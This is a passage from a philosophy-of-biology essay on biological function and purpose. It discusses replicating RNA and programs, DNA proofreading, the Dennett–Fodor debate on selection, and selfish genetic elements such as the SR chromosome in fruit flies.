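Suppose a copying error damages the recognition sequence in one molecule, so that the enzyme can't attach to it. On the selected-effects account, binding is still the function of that sequence, since it descends from sequences that selection favoured because they bound the enzyme. The damaged sequence therefore malfunctions, meaning that it has a function it can't perform.

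This case is a problem for Cummins's account. The damaged sequence contributes nothing to making RNA, so on that account it has no function in the process. An observer can say that the mixture now makes less RNA, but not that the sequence has malfunctioned.

Brandon Conley proposed in 2023 that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems, an answer Dong and Piccinini describe with approval in *Rethinking Biological Functions*. The damaged sequence fails by comparison with the other RNA molecules in the tube, without any reference to selection. This works as long as most of the others are intact. If a contaminant disabled the sequence in every molecule, there would be no working ones left for comparison, and a causal-role theorist would have to look back to earlier molecules. Justin Garson, who defends selected effects, has similarly argued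 that what is typical of a part has to include a stretch of the past. Conley could accept this without giving up much, because the claim that earlier molecules bound the enzyme doesn't imply that selection favoured them for it.

The selected-effects account also has awkward results. Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest an unfamiliar sugar. The mutation may save its life, but on this account digesting the sugar is not yet a function. Ratti and Germain give the example of flat feet, which used to exempt men from military service. If avoiding service led flat-footed men to have more children, then avoiding it would be a function of flat feet, which no physiologist would accept. Ratti and Germain conclude that biologists should stop using the word "function", because people who use it in one sense keep drawing conclusions that hold only in the other.

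That seems too drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several theorists accept two notions of function, one of which explains why a trait is present. People who ask whether copying is *for* anything usually want to know why the copied thing is there, so selected effects are the more relevant notion. Cummins's account is better suited to working out how the tube of RNA operates.

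### Bedau's clay crystals

If a function requires only selection, even clay crystals may have functions. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that they were the first things to evolve on Earth. A crystal grows by adding layers, and irregularities in one layer can carry over into the next. When a piece breaks off, it can start a new crystal with the same irregularities. Any irregularities that make crystals grow or break up faster will become more common.

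Bedau (1991) bases an objection on crystals of this kind in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, presents it as a counterexample to the claim that selection is sufficient for function. In a lifeless world, crystals could copy their irregularities, vary and undergo natural selection. Yet nothing in that world would have a purpose, since nothing is good or bad for a crystal. The objection requires only that clay could have evolved in this way, not that it ever did on Earth.

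Nguyen considers a simple fix: restricting functions to parts of living things. This excludes the crystals, but it also excludes the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes, which is not part of anything alive. The restriction also looks arbitrary unless somebody can explain why being alive matters for having a function. (The organisational account, which bases functions on the way organisms maintain themselves, tries to explain this.) The fix also doesn't work on every definition of life. Nguyen notes that Bedau himself later defended a definition under which the crystals would count as living.

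A defender of selected effects can instead accept that the crystals have functions. Millikan can do this readily because she offers a theoretical definition of "function", like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, rather than an account of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Such a theory can be acceptable despite a few odd-sounding results, as long as it explains enough.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, tries to say more precisely which selection processes create functions. He argues that a theory of function can explain why a trait exists, and meet the other usual requirements, without restricting functions to things that are copied. Connections between brain cells do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this gives them functions. On his account, a trait's function is an activity that caused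 things with the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in the same population.

Without a restriction on what counts as a population, this would apply to a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones. Few people would say that a rock is hard in order to resist the waves. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. This excludes the rocks only if they don't affect one another in this way, which is debatable, since rocks on a beach shelter one another and grind one another down. Roloff would keep Millikan's original requirement that only copies can have functions, which rules out the rocks directly.

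Neither proposal rules out functions in the clay crystals. The crystals would be copies, and if they grew from the same dissolved minerals, each would leave less for the rest. The RNA molecules also meet both requirements, since they shared a limited supply of enzyme and building blocks. Anyone who says the RNA has functions because of its history will have trouble denying that the crystals have them too.

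*Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) raises a more basic worry. Bauer believes that natural functions are real but thinks that defenders of selected effects owe the sceptic a better answer. Some lineages continue and others die out, and the sceptic can ask why dying out should count as *failure*. Standards guide what people do, but no standard keeps a lineage going. An effect can also appear in an explanation without being a purpose, since the Moon's gravity explains the tides but does not have the purpose of raising them.

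Selection can supply at most a modest kind of failure, in which a thing doesn't do what its ancestors did to leave copies. A damaged recognition sequence fails in that sense. If a purpose must also benefit someone, then neither the clay nor the RNA has one, because nothing in the tube is better off when the enzyme binds. Bedau's opponents can accept this, so much of the dispute is about how much the word "purpose" should include.

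### Programs that arose from random code

Spiegelman's group took both the enzyme and the first RNA from living things. Computer programs allow experimenters to start with much less. In the best-known earlier system, Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray started with a self-copying program he had written. The computer scientist John Koza found that random search could find self-copying programs, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts.

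In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs ran in an adapted version of Brainfuck, a very small programming language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, raise or lower a byte by one, repeat a passage, or copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. All other values do nothing when the computer reaches them. Instructions and data share the same tape, so a program can overwrite itself.

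In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random and joins each pair into a tape of 128 bytes. It runs each tape for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns the halves to the "soup". It also changes a few bytes at random. No part of the set-up scores the programs or rewards copying.

The researchers could not reliably recognise a self-copying program by inspecting it, so they looked for the effect of one on the whole soup. Their measure, which they call high-order entropy, is

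*H* − *K*/*n*,

where *H* is Shannon's measure of information per byte, *K* is the length of the shortest possible description of the soup, and *n* is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so they used the size of the soup after ordinary file compression. In a random soup *H* is high, but the soup can't be compressed, so the two terms cancel. If one program has filled the soup with copies, the bytes are still varied but the whole compresses to very little, and the measure rises. They counted a run as a success when the measure reached 1. What they detected, then, was a takeover by copies and not the first copying program.

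Such takeovers happened in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first self-copying program appeared at about epoch 2,355. A program they extracted from another run moves one pointer forwards and the other backwards, copying a byte at each step. This reverses the bytes, but the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy works. The loop copies the program itself, so the program needs no separate description like the tape of von Neumann's automaton.

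Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off the random changes. When they stopped runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover, which suggested that self-copying programs were rarely there at the start. They concluded that most self-copying programs arose because programs rewrote themselves and one another. How often takeovers happened also depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, nearly every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none happened after billions of executions. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes.

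Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, challenged the conclusion about how the programs arise. Two of them had worked on the 2024 study, so this was not an independent replication, but they had a better instrument. Their detector runs a program against random bytes for five generations, repeats this in parallel, and counts how many bytes stay the same. A program passes if it scores at least 48 out of 64. This allowed them to compare the soup with simple guessing:

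| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Programs running on one another in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup produces | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the useful value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

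With a suitable mixture of bytes, guessing finds self-copying programs much faster than the soup does. The researchers also blocked copying steps that built longer strings out of pieces from several sources. Self-copying programs still appeared, at most somewhat more slowly, but they no longer took over. Interaction between programs therefore lets self-copying ones spread, but does not seem to be needed for finding them. The 2024 observation that self-copying programs arise from random code still holds.

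### Whether the programs have purposes

The researchers put a copying instruction into the language, so that instruction has the design-based purpose of copying one byte. Nobody designed the programs that use it to copy themselves. Mills and his colleagues deliberately favoured fast-copying molecules by shortening the intervals, but nobody deliberately favoured these programs. They spread because a program that writes itself over its neighbour leaves more copies than one that doesn't.

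On Cummins's account, the loop in the first such program already has a function, because it contributes to the program's capacity to copy itself, but on the selected-effects account it has none yet, because it arose by accident. After a takeover, the soup is full of loops that exist because earlier loops copied themselves, so copying has become their function. The programs also overwrite one another, which satisfies Garson's condition on populations.

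Bytes that do nothing and merely get copied along with the loop have no selected-effects function, but it can be hard to tell which bytes those are. In one experiment with a single long tape, the self-copying programs usually began with a long stretch of code that did nothing. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues think this stretch protected the programs, because the computer started at random points on the tape and starting in the middle of a working loop usually caused an error. If they are right, the idle code had a function.

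In the guessing experiments, a computer that draws 64 bytes at random might produce exactly the program that has just taken over the soup in another experiment. The two programs would be identical and do the same things, but on the selected-effects account only the one in the soup would have a function. A defender of the account can answer that having a function is like being somebody's sister, which you couldn't learn by examining the woman alone. That answer is consistent, but it means that this kind of function makes no difference to what a program does next.

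Neither program intends to copy itself. The loop moves bytes from one place to another until the computer stops it, and nothing in the program represents a finished copy. The program will copy itself over a neighbour even if that neighbour is already identical to it.

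## The enzyme that corrects copying errors

Unlike the copying programs in the computer soup, which never check their copies, DNA polymerase removes most of the wrong bases it adds. Biologists call this proofreading, a word borrowed from people who read a text, notice mistakes and intend to correct them. If any molecule in the cell has intentions, DNA polymerase seems a good candidate.

### How polymerase removes a wrong base

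Most wrong bases never get into the new strand. When a loose building block drifts into the enzyme, the enzyme closes around it, and the block reacts easily only if it forms a pair of the right shape with the template base. In 1997 the chemist Eric Kool and his colleagues tested how much this depends on shape. They made a molecule shaped almost like thymine but barely able to form hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold base pairs together. A bacterial polymerase put adenine opposite it almost as efficiently as opposite real thymine.

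Occasionally a wrong base does get in. Polymerases that proofread have a second working site, about three nanometres from the first in the best-studied example, which cuts bases off the end of the new strand. Removal goes like this:

1. The wrong base fits badly, so the end of the strand points in slightly the wrong direction and the next base joins much more slowly than usual.
2. During the delay, the last few bases come loose from the template. The loose end moves to the cutting site, which accepts only single-stranded DNA.
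3. The cutting site removes the wrong base, and sometimes a few of its neighbours.
4. The shortened end pairs with the template again and returns to the first site, and copying resumes.

After adding a base, the enzyme can either add the next one or cut off the one it just added. A bad fit makes cutting more likely, so the enzyme can remove errors without looking up which base ought to be there. In 1991 Kenneth Johnson and his colleagues published measurements of both rates for the polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria. After a correct base, the enzyme adds the next one at a rate of about 300 per second and cuts at about 0.2 per second. After a wrong base, adding slows to about 0.01 per second and cutting speeds up to about 2 per second. The enzyme therefore removes a wrong base about 99.5 per cent of the time.

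The enzyme also removes about one correct base in 1,500. If one added base in 100,000 is wrong, it cuts out more than 60 correct bases for every wrong one. That record would be unacceptable in a human proofreader, but it does little harm here because the enzyme nearly always puts the same base back.

### How a bacterium tells the old strand from the new

Once a mismatch has escaped proofreading and lies inside a finished double helix, it is no longer obvious which base is wrong. If guanine sits opposite thymine, replacing either base would restore a proper pair, but replacing the original one would make the mutation permanent. Proofreading avoids this problem because it works only at the growing end of the new strand.

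In the bacterium *E. coli*, chemical marks distinguish the old strand from the new one. An enzyme attaches a methyl group to the adenine wherever the sequence GATC occurs. The enzyme takes a few minutes to reach newly copied DNA, so for a short time only the old strand is marked. A protein called MutS binds to the mismatch and, with a second protein, MutL, activates a third, MutH, which cuts the unmarked strand at a nearby GATC. Other enzymes then remove the stretch of that strand from the cut to just past the mismatch, polymerase fills the gap, and another enzyme seals it. The cut may be a thousand bases from the mismatch, and the cell then replaces that whole stretch.

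In the early 1980s, experimenters built DNA with mismatched bases, marked one strand, both or neither, and put it into bacteria. When one strand was marked, the bacteria mostly replaced the base on the unmarked strand. When neither was marked, they might replace either base, and when both were marked, they made few repairs. Human cells don't use these marks. They seem to rely on breaks in the new strand and on which way a ring-shaped protein faces as it slides along the DNA with the polymerase.

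In this system, an "error" is any mismatch with the old strand, even if the new base would be better for the cell. Suppose a mutation ruined one of the bacterium's genes many generations ago, and polymerase now happens to add the base that would restore it. The repair enzymes will replace that base, as they would any other mismatch on the new strand, and put the ruined version back.

### How many errors are left

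A human cell copies about six billion base pairs before it divides. Each double helix becomes two, each with one new strand, so the polymerases add about 12 billion bases. The table uses common textbook estimates for the three stages.

| Stage | Errors that get past it | Errors left per base added | Errors left in 12 billion bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 1 per 100,000 bases added | 1 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
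| Proofreading | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1,200 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.2 |

The last line multiplies 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁰ by 12 billion, which gives 1.2 errors. Each error goes to one of the two daughter cells, so each cell gets 0.6 of an error on average.

These are round numbers. Estimates for base selection run from about one error in 10,000 to one in a million, depending on the polymerase and the bases. Proofreading improves accuracy by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and mismatch repair by 100 to 1,000. If mismatch repair let through one error in 100 and the other figures stayed the same, there would be 12 errors, or six per daughter cell. Using the least accurate estimate for every stage would give 1,200 errors, which is far too many, because a child has only some 60 or 70 new single-letter mutations. Most of these come from the father, and a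 30-year-old man's sperm are the product of perhaps 400 rounds of copying, so there is less than one new mutation per round.

Multiplying also assumes that each stage catches the same share of errors no matter how many reach it, which is only roughly true. In *E. coli* strains with badly defective proofreading, so many mismatches get through that they overwhelm the repair system.

### Rosenberg's substitution test

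Alexander Rosenberg, a philosopher of biology, discussed the biochemists' way of talking in a 1986 chapter called "Intention and Action Among the Macromolecules". His examples came from Lubert Stryer's textbook *Biochemistry* and concerned a different enzyme that also corrects errors. Before a cell can build a protein, enzymes called synthetases attach each amino acid to the small RNA molecule that carries it. Isoleucine is hard for its synthetase to distinguish from valine, an amino acid that is almost identical but slightly smaller. Stryer wrote that the enzyme corrects its own errors, and asked how it avoids destroying the "desired" intermediate.

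The synthetase distinguishes valine from isoleucine largely by size. It has a second pocket that destroys what fits into it, which includes valine but not the larger isoleucine.

Rosenberg thought that a test from the philosophy of language shows why such talk is not literally true. As the case of George IV and the author of *Waverley* showed, a statement about what somebody wonders or wants can become false when one name for a thing replaces another. Suppose an editor wants to delete a misspelled word, not knowing that it is the author's private joke. It doesn't follow that she wants to delete the author's private joke. Now suppose polymerase "recognises" a mismatched thymine that would eventually have caused a tumour if left in place. A biochemist can say equally well that polymerase recognised the base that would have caused a tumour, because "recognises" means only that the enzyme reacts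 to the base in a certain way, and it does so whatever anyone calls the base.

Rosenberg also claimed that whenever biologists describe a state of a large molecule in terms of knowledge and desire, there is a purely physical description of manageable length and a manageable list of consequences. He concluded that the mental words are dispensable. Dennett replied that this was more an ideal of molecular biologists than something they had achieved. Forty years later, they have achieved a good deal of it, and the T7 measurements are an example.

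The substitution test is weaker than it looks. Substitution works because biochemists use "recognises" to mean "reacts to". Anybody who thought that the enzyme literally recognised errors would refuse to substitute, and the test alone couldn't prove them wrong. The chemistry does count against them. The enzyme would have to treat the base as an error and not just as a bad fit, and experiments suggest that it responds to fit. A polymerase will accept Kool's imitation thymine, which is not a natural DNA base, and a proofreading polymerase cuts out correct bases when the end of the strand comes loose.

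### Dennett's reply

Dennett accepted in 1987 that the enzyme does not know it is correcting errors. He argued that the intensionality Rosenberg found missing from the enzyme reappears in the history that produced it. Natural selection favoured polymerases with a cutting site because they removed errors. The removed bases also had a certain weight and a certain number of nitrogen atoms, but those properties had nothing to do with why the cutting site spread. So a biologist explaining why the enzyme exists cannot replace "errors" with just any other true description of the same bases.

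He was being deliberately provocative when he said that Mother Nature appreciates the error as an error even though the enzyme does not. By Mother Nature he meant natural selection, which he insisted has no foresight and does not represent its choices or the reasons for them. When a good design happens to arise, organisms with that design leave more copies. He thought biologists could describe all this without the language of reasons, but the description would be long and full of irrelevant detail, and they would miss the pattern that lets them work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

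Dennett also thought that anyone who says that eyes are for seeing is committed to the claim that selection favoured eyes because they see. As with claims about desires, replacing a term in this claim with another term for the same thing can make it false. In his view, biologists could avoid such language only by giving up talk of functions altogether.

### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make the distinctions that Dennett's reply requires. He begins with frogs, which snap at flies. Where frogs live, nearly all small black things moving through the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things will catch the same number of flies and, other things being equal, leave the same number of offspring. Did selection favour snapping at flies, or snapping at small black things?

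The same question arises for polymerase. The enzyme removes mismatched bases, but it also removes bases from strand ends that fit badly, uses up building blocks and slows copying a little. A polymerase with a cutting site has all these properties, and they all spread with it. Dennett can say that selection favoured this polymerase for removing errors, and not for wasting building blocks, only if something makes that true.

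Fodor considers two possibilities. One is that something has the difference between the properties in mind. A gardener who breeds zinnias to sell may end up with zinnias that have elaborate roots, because those happen to fetch the best prices. She is still breeding for price and not for roots, because she cares about price. If the plants with short roots had sold better, she would have kept those instead. Natural selection has no mind, and Mother Nature, who would have one, is fictional, so this cannot be how natural selection distinguishes one property from another.

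The other possibility is a law of nature under which creatures with one trait win against creatures with another. Fodor thinks such laws are very unlikely. Being green helps an animal to hide only if its background is green, and being well hidden can make it harder to find a mate. Being large helps in some places and being small in others. The effect of any one trait also depends on the rest of the animal, because whole organisms live or die. Fodor concludes that without a mind or a law, nothing makes it true that selection favoured one of two properties that always occur together rather than the other. Sober (2008) points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (the Yiddish phrase means an old wives' tale) that if Fodor is right, natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they have.

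Fodor extended the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, read the book as saying that selection can never favour one of two such traits without favouring the other. In an exchange with Sober that year, Fodor denied this and said the book's main thesis was that there can be no *theory* of selection for traits. If the book claims only this, Dennett's reply still holds. It depends only on the particular claim that selection favoured this cutting site because it removes errors, and historians regularly explain what caused particular wars or elections without a general theory of either.

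### Selection of and selection for

The argument depends on a distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which Sober had already drawn in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Fodor describes in a note one of the sorting devices Sober used to illustrate it. Somebody runs a mixture of round and square pebbles through a filter with round holes. All the round pebbles are red, and none of the square ones are. Only red pebbles come out, so there has been selection *of* red pebbles. But the filter selects *for* roundness, because being round is what causes a pebble to get through.

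To see this, we only need to know that a round green pebble would fall through the filter and a square red one would not. We don't need to attribute any intention to the filter. Philosophers call such statements about what would have happened counterfactuals. The shape of the holes makes them true, even if nobody ever pours in a green pebble.

Fodor accepts the intuition about the filter but doubts that it helps Darwin's theory. He says the device's mechanics determine which pebbles would pass, without any law of selection. He adds that competition is central to natural selection, whereas the device would sort a single pebble the same way. His point about mechanics concedes too much, because if the workings of a filter can settle a counterfactual, then minds and laws of selection are not the only things that can, and the workings of cells may do so too. Competition affects how quickly one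 kind of bacterium replaces another, but it doesn't change which damaged gene made a cell grow slowly.

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, gives this kind of answer for blood. The molecule that carries oxygen is also red, because of the iron in it. Animals whose molecules bound oxygen less well would leave fewer offspring, but animals whose molecules were merely less red would not. Chemistry and local conditions, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, are enough to produce this difference. Rosenberg adds that Fodor applies a double standard, since he accepts economic "laws" with many exceptions, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good.

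Rosenberg's other answer is less convincing. He says that in nature there is only selection against traits, never selection for them. The environment removes organisms that fall below some minimum and leaves the rest, so Darwin's theory never has to specify which of two harmless properties was favoured. Many traits do survive because nothing was wrong with them, but the same puzzle arises for selection against. The animals that died out for lack of oxygen also lacked red blood, and we still have to say which lack killed them. Rosenberg uses counterfactuals to settle this, but they would have worked just as well to identify which trait was selected for.

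Biologists can test the counterfactuals for polymerase by building the enzymes. *E. coli* strains whose cutting site doesn't work can mutate hundreds or thousands of times as fast as normal ones. Mice without proofreading in one of their main polymerases develop tumours and die young. Some mutant polymerases of another virus, T4, cut more often than the normal enzyme, so they make fewer errors at certain sites but also waste more correct bases. A polymerase that cut right and wrong bases equally often would therefore waste bases without improving accuracy. All this supports Dennett's claim that the cutting site spread because it removes errors, and that the wasted building blocks are a side effect.

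Bacteria also provide a real case of selection of a gene without selection for it. Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing in flasks since 1988. By 10,000 generations, three of the twelve had lost working mismatch repair and were mutating much faster than before. The researchers' explanation was that cells with broken repair produce more mutations of every kind, including occasional useful ones. When selection for a useful mutation made it spread, the broken repair gene in the same cells spread too.

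Experiments can't always decide between two descriptions of what selection favoured. For example, they can't show whether selection favoured this enzyme for removing errors or for removing harmful errors. Only removing harmful errors helps a cell survive, since removing a harmless error makes no difference and removing a useful one is a loss. The enzyme removes all three kinds because it can't distinguish them. Dennett would say that when two readings are equally well supported, there is no further fact to find. In Rosenberg's more fanciful example, a molecule is "hexed" if a qualified witch has blessed it. He asks how anyone could show that selection favoured binding oxygen rather than "binding oxygen or being hexed". He replies that every law in science faces this problem, so it isn't a particular weakness of Darwin's theory.

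### Reasons without an intention

Sober's distinction rescues Dennett's claim about errors, but it also makes Mother Nature unnecessary. Ordinary causal explanations can also become false when one description of a thing is replaced with another description of the same thing. Suppose a bridge collapsed because one bolt was rusty, and the rusty bolt was the only one made on a Tuesday. The bridge did not collapse because the bolt was made on a Tuesday. This difference doesn't depend on anything recognizing the rust as rust. The claim that the cutting site spread because it removes errors is intensional for the same reason, since its truth depends on which property made the difference.

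Dennett (1993) resists this conclusion in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to Jon Ringen, who held that biologists can make sense of "selection for" without treating evolution as if it had a mind. Dennett thinks they cannot, because in practice they need idealised assumptions about good design to pick out real cases. He also thinks natural selection differs from a human engineer only in degree, since some engineers are dull and stick to whatever solution occurs to them. Ringen has the better case. A biologist may well need to think like an engineer to guess what a cutting site is for, but mice without the site would have developed tumours regardless of what anyone thought.

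*Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized* (2001) attributes the disagreement between Dennett and Fodor largely to their different views of what the theory of natural selection includes and what a theory of intentionality has to explain. They start closer together on "selection for" than they seem to, since both find it hard to see how selection could favour one property over another without something like a mind. Fodor concludes that it can't, while Dennett is willing to describe evolution as if it had a mind.

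Even if Dennett is right that evolution responds to reasons, the reason polymerase has a cutting site, which would involve errors, would not be the enzyme's own. The enzyme meets none of the three criteria for intention. It has no state that represents a matched pair before one exists, or how to produce one. A bad fit slows the enzyme down, which leads it to cut out the mismatch. The enzyme would also carry on if the outcome lost its value. A rat that no longer wants the food may stop pressing the lever, but polymerase keeps removing errors even in a flask where new mutations would help.

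Natural selection doesn't meet the criteria either, because by Dennett's own description it doesn't represent or anticipate outcomes. So even if he is right that the process contains reasons, it doesn't contain intention. He also argues that human intentionality derives from this process, which is a much bolder claim.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are real purposes. Rosenberg says that nature has no purposes, only the appearance of them. Dennett says that teleology is neither an illusion nor irreducible. *Biological Teleology, Reductionism, and Verbal Disputes* argues that such disagreements are mostly about words. This seems right here, because Rosenberg and Dennett can agree on every fact about how the cutting site spread and still differ over whether to call the result a purpose.

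Some laboratory technicians do intend to avoid copying errors. The hot-spring enzyme used in the standard polymerase chain reaction has no working proofreading site. A technician who needs accurate copies can buy a polymerase that has one, and she chooses it because it removes errors. If she learns that a few errors won't matter, she may go back to the cheaper enzyme.

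## Genes that spread at the organism's expense

The cutting site on DNA polymerase spread because cells that made fewer copying errors did better. A gene can also spread while harming the organism that carries it. The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has a variant of the X chromosome called SR, for "sex ratio". Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and the other half carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. A male with SR has daughters but no fertile sons.

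The cells that become sperm divide twice. Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020) explain in *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation* that in an SR male the Y chromosome is tightly condensed at the second division and doesn't separate properly. The cells that should have received it never develop, so over 99 per cent of the sperm carry SR. According to *Winter is coming*, a study of sperm competition in flies, the rest carry no sex chromosome and produce infertile sons.

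SR males make fewer sperm than other males, but Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) report in *Ancient gene drives* that these males still make enough to fertilise a female's eggs. An SR male passes his X to nearly all his offspring instead of the usual half, so SR reaches about twice as many of a male's offspring as an ordinary X would, which is why it spreads.

The male himself gains nothing from SR. Females of this species usually mate with several males, whose sperm then compete, so a male with fewer sperm fathers fewer young. As SR becomes common, males also become scarce, so a son will on average leave more offspring than a daughter, but an SR male has no fertile sons. Biologists call what SR does segregation distortion because it upsets segregation, the process that normally gives each chromosome in a pair an even chance of reaching the offspring.

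### How fast a distorting gene spreads

The arithmetic is easier for a gene that distorts segregation in both sexes and is on an ordinary chromosome. Suppose the gene, A, does not harm its carriers and the flies mate at random. Let *p* be the share of copies in the population that are A, and *q* = 1 − *p* the share that are the normal version, a. Then *p*² of the flies have two copies of A, 2*pq* have one copy of each, and *q*² have two copies of a.

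A fly with one copy of the distorting gene and one of its normal counterpart is a heterozygote. The review *Segregation distorters* uses *k* for the share of a heterozygote's successful eggs or sperm that carry the distorting gene. *k* is 0.5 when segregation is fair and 1 when distortion is complete.

All the eggs and sperm of AA flies carry A, and so does a share *k* of those from heterozygotes. The frequency of A in the next generation is therefore

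*p*′ = *p*² + 2*pqk*.

Because *p* + *q* = 1, the old frequency *p* can also be written as *p*² + *pq*. Subtracting this from *p*′ gives the change in one generation:

Δ*p* = 2*pqk* − *pq* = *pq*(2*k* − 1).

The gene's frequency does not change under fair segregation, but under complete distortion it rises in one generation by *pq*, half the frequency of heterozygotes. *Evading resistance to gene drives* gives the same figure for the normal version's loss.

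If A makes up 1 per cent of the copies and *k* is 0.95, its frequency rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.0089 in one generation, to about 0.019. It nearly doubles again in the next generation. If nothing else changes, the frequency passes one half in the seventh generation and 99 per cent in the tenth.

By the same arithmetic, such a gene can spread even if it does its carriers considerable harm. While A is rare, nearly all its copies are in heterozygotes, so the number of copies multiplies by about 2*k*, or 1.9, each generation if carriers leave as many offspring as other flies. If carriers leave 40 per cent fewer offspring, the number still multiplies by 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. The gene stops spreading only if they leave at least about 47 per cent fewer.

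SR spreads more slowly than this because it gains an advantage only when it passes through a male. A driving X with complete distortion and no costs would increase by about 28 per cent a generation while it was rare.

### Why SR has not taken over

If SR spread without limit, there would eventually be no males, and the population would die out. Price and colleagues report that this can happen in the laboratory. In the wild, SR is most common near the border between the United States and Mexico, where it makes up about 30 per cent of X chromosomes. It becomes rarer towards the north and is absent in Canada. This pattern has hardly changed in 80 years.

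SR's spread is limited partly because females with two copies of it produce fewer than half as many offspring as other females, and such females become more common as SR does. SR males are also at a greater disadvantage in the north, where SR is rarest, because females there mate with more males. A mathematical model suggests that this mating pattern could keep SR at a stable frequency in combination with the females' reduced fertility, but not alone.

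The harm to the organism can also depend on its surroundings. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* reports that males with a driving X chromosome and females with two copies died at higher rates than others, and that exposure to a pesticide changed the size of the difference. Females with a single copy had more offspring than females with none.

It is harder to explain why the fly's other genes have not stopped SR. Most of them would do better if the fly had sons as well, so selection should favour any mutation that blocks the distortion. This happened in a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, after a driving X called *Paris* spread out of south-east Africa over about two decades. Genes that suppress *Paris* spread in each place within years of its arrival. Researchers have searched repeatedly for a suppressor of SR without finding one, even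 though SR is about 813,000 years old by Fuller and colleagues' estimate.

Nobody has found anything in SR that responds to the number of males left. An agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible, and could foresee the males running out, would hold back before the last ones disappeared. This is a reason not to describe SR as wanting to be copied and not caring about the fly.

### What Dawkins meant by "selfish"

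Dawkins knew that genes have no motives. In *The Selfish Gene* he allowed himself to write as if they had conscious aims, "always reassuring ourselves that we could translate our sloppy language back into respectable terms". He defined an entity as selfish if it increases its own chances of survival at the expense of another's. This definition concerns only effects. For a gene, survival means leaving copies, so "SR is selfish" means that SR's effect on sperm leaves more copies of SR, and fewer of its rivals, than there would otherwise have been.

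In this sense, a gene that leads a mother to feed her young can be as selfish as SR, because it spreads by helping offspring that are likely to carry it. Biologists therefore reserve the term "selfish genetic element" for DNA like SR that spreads at the expense of the rest of the genome. The claim that all genes are selfish doesn't mean that they all behave like SR.

The British philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in "Gene-Juggling", a 1979 article in the journal *Philosophy*. She wrote that genes can't be selfish or unselfish, "any more than atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". Selfishness is a motive, and she also accused Dawkins of illegitimately using claims about genes to support the crude view of human psychology that people are fundamentally selfish.

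Dawkins replied in the same journal in 1981 with "In Defence of Selfish Genes". He said that he had defined "selfish" in terms of effects, and that a critic who disliked the definition could not substitute her own and then call the result nonsense. He asked why Midgley hadn't also objected that fundamental particles can't have charm, since physicists use "charm" for a property unrelated to being charming.

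Dawkins was right that his definition makes the claim about genes intelligible, and Midgley's list of absurdities does not refute it. But she had a point about people. *The Selfish Gene* urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish", which does not follow from how genes spread. Selection can favour a gene because it makes parents love their children, and that love is still real. Dawkins later accepted this criticism, and in the 2006 edition he asked readers to mentally delete the sentence.

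Dawkins's comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because people who hear that a gene is selfish do draw conclusions about motives, while nobody does so on hearing that a particle has charm. Veit (2021) notes in *Agential thinking* that Dawkins came to think "The Immortal Gene" might have been a better title for *The Selfish Gene*.

### Haig's defence of genes as strategists

The evolutionary biologist David Haig treats genes as strategists because he finds this leads to discoveries. His best-known work is on genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. When a mouse embryo takes extra nourishment from its mother, it may leave less for her later young. A gene the embryo got from its mother has a good chance of being in those young too. A gene from its father is less likely to be in them, because she may have her next litter with a different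 male. Haig therefore expected genes from fathers to tend to promote the embryo's growth, and genes from mothers to restrain it.

Two mouse genes fit the prediction well. *Igf2* makes a protein that promotes growth, and in most of the embryo's tissues only the father's copy is active. *Igf2r* makes a protein that removes this growth factor, and only the mother's copy is active. A pup that inherits a broken *Igf2* from its father grows to about 60 per cent of normal size, but one that inherits the broken copy from its mother is normal in size.

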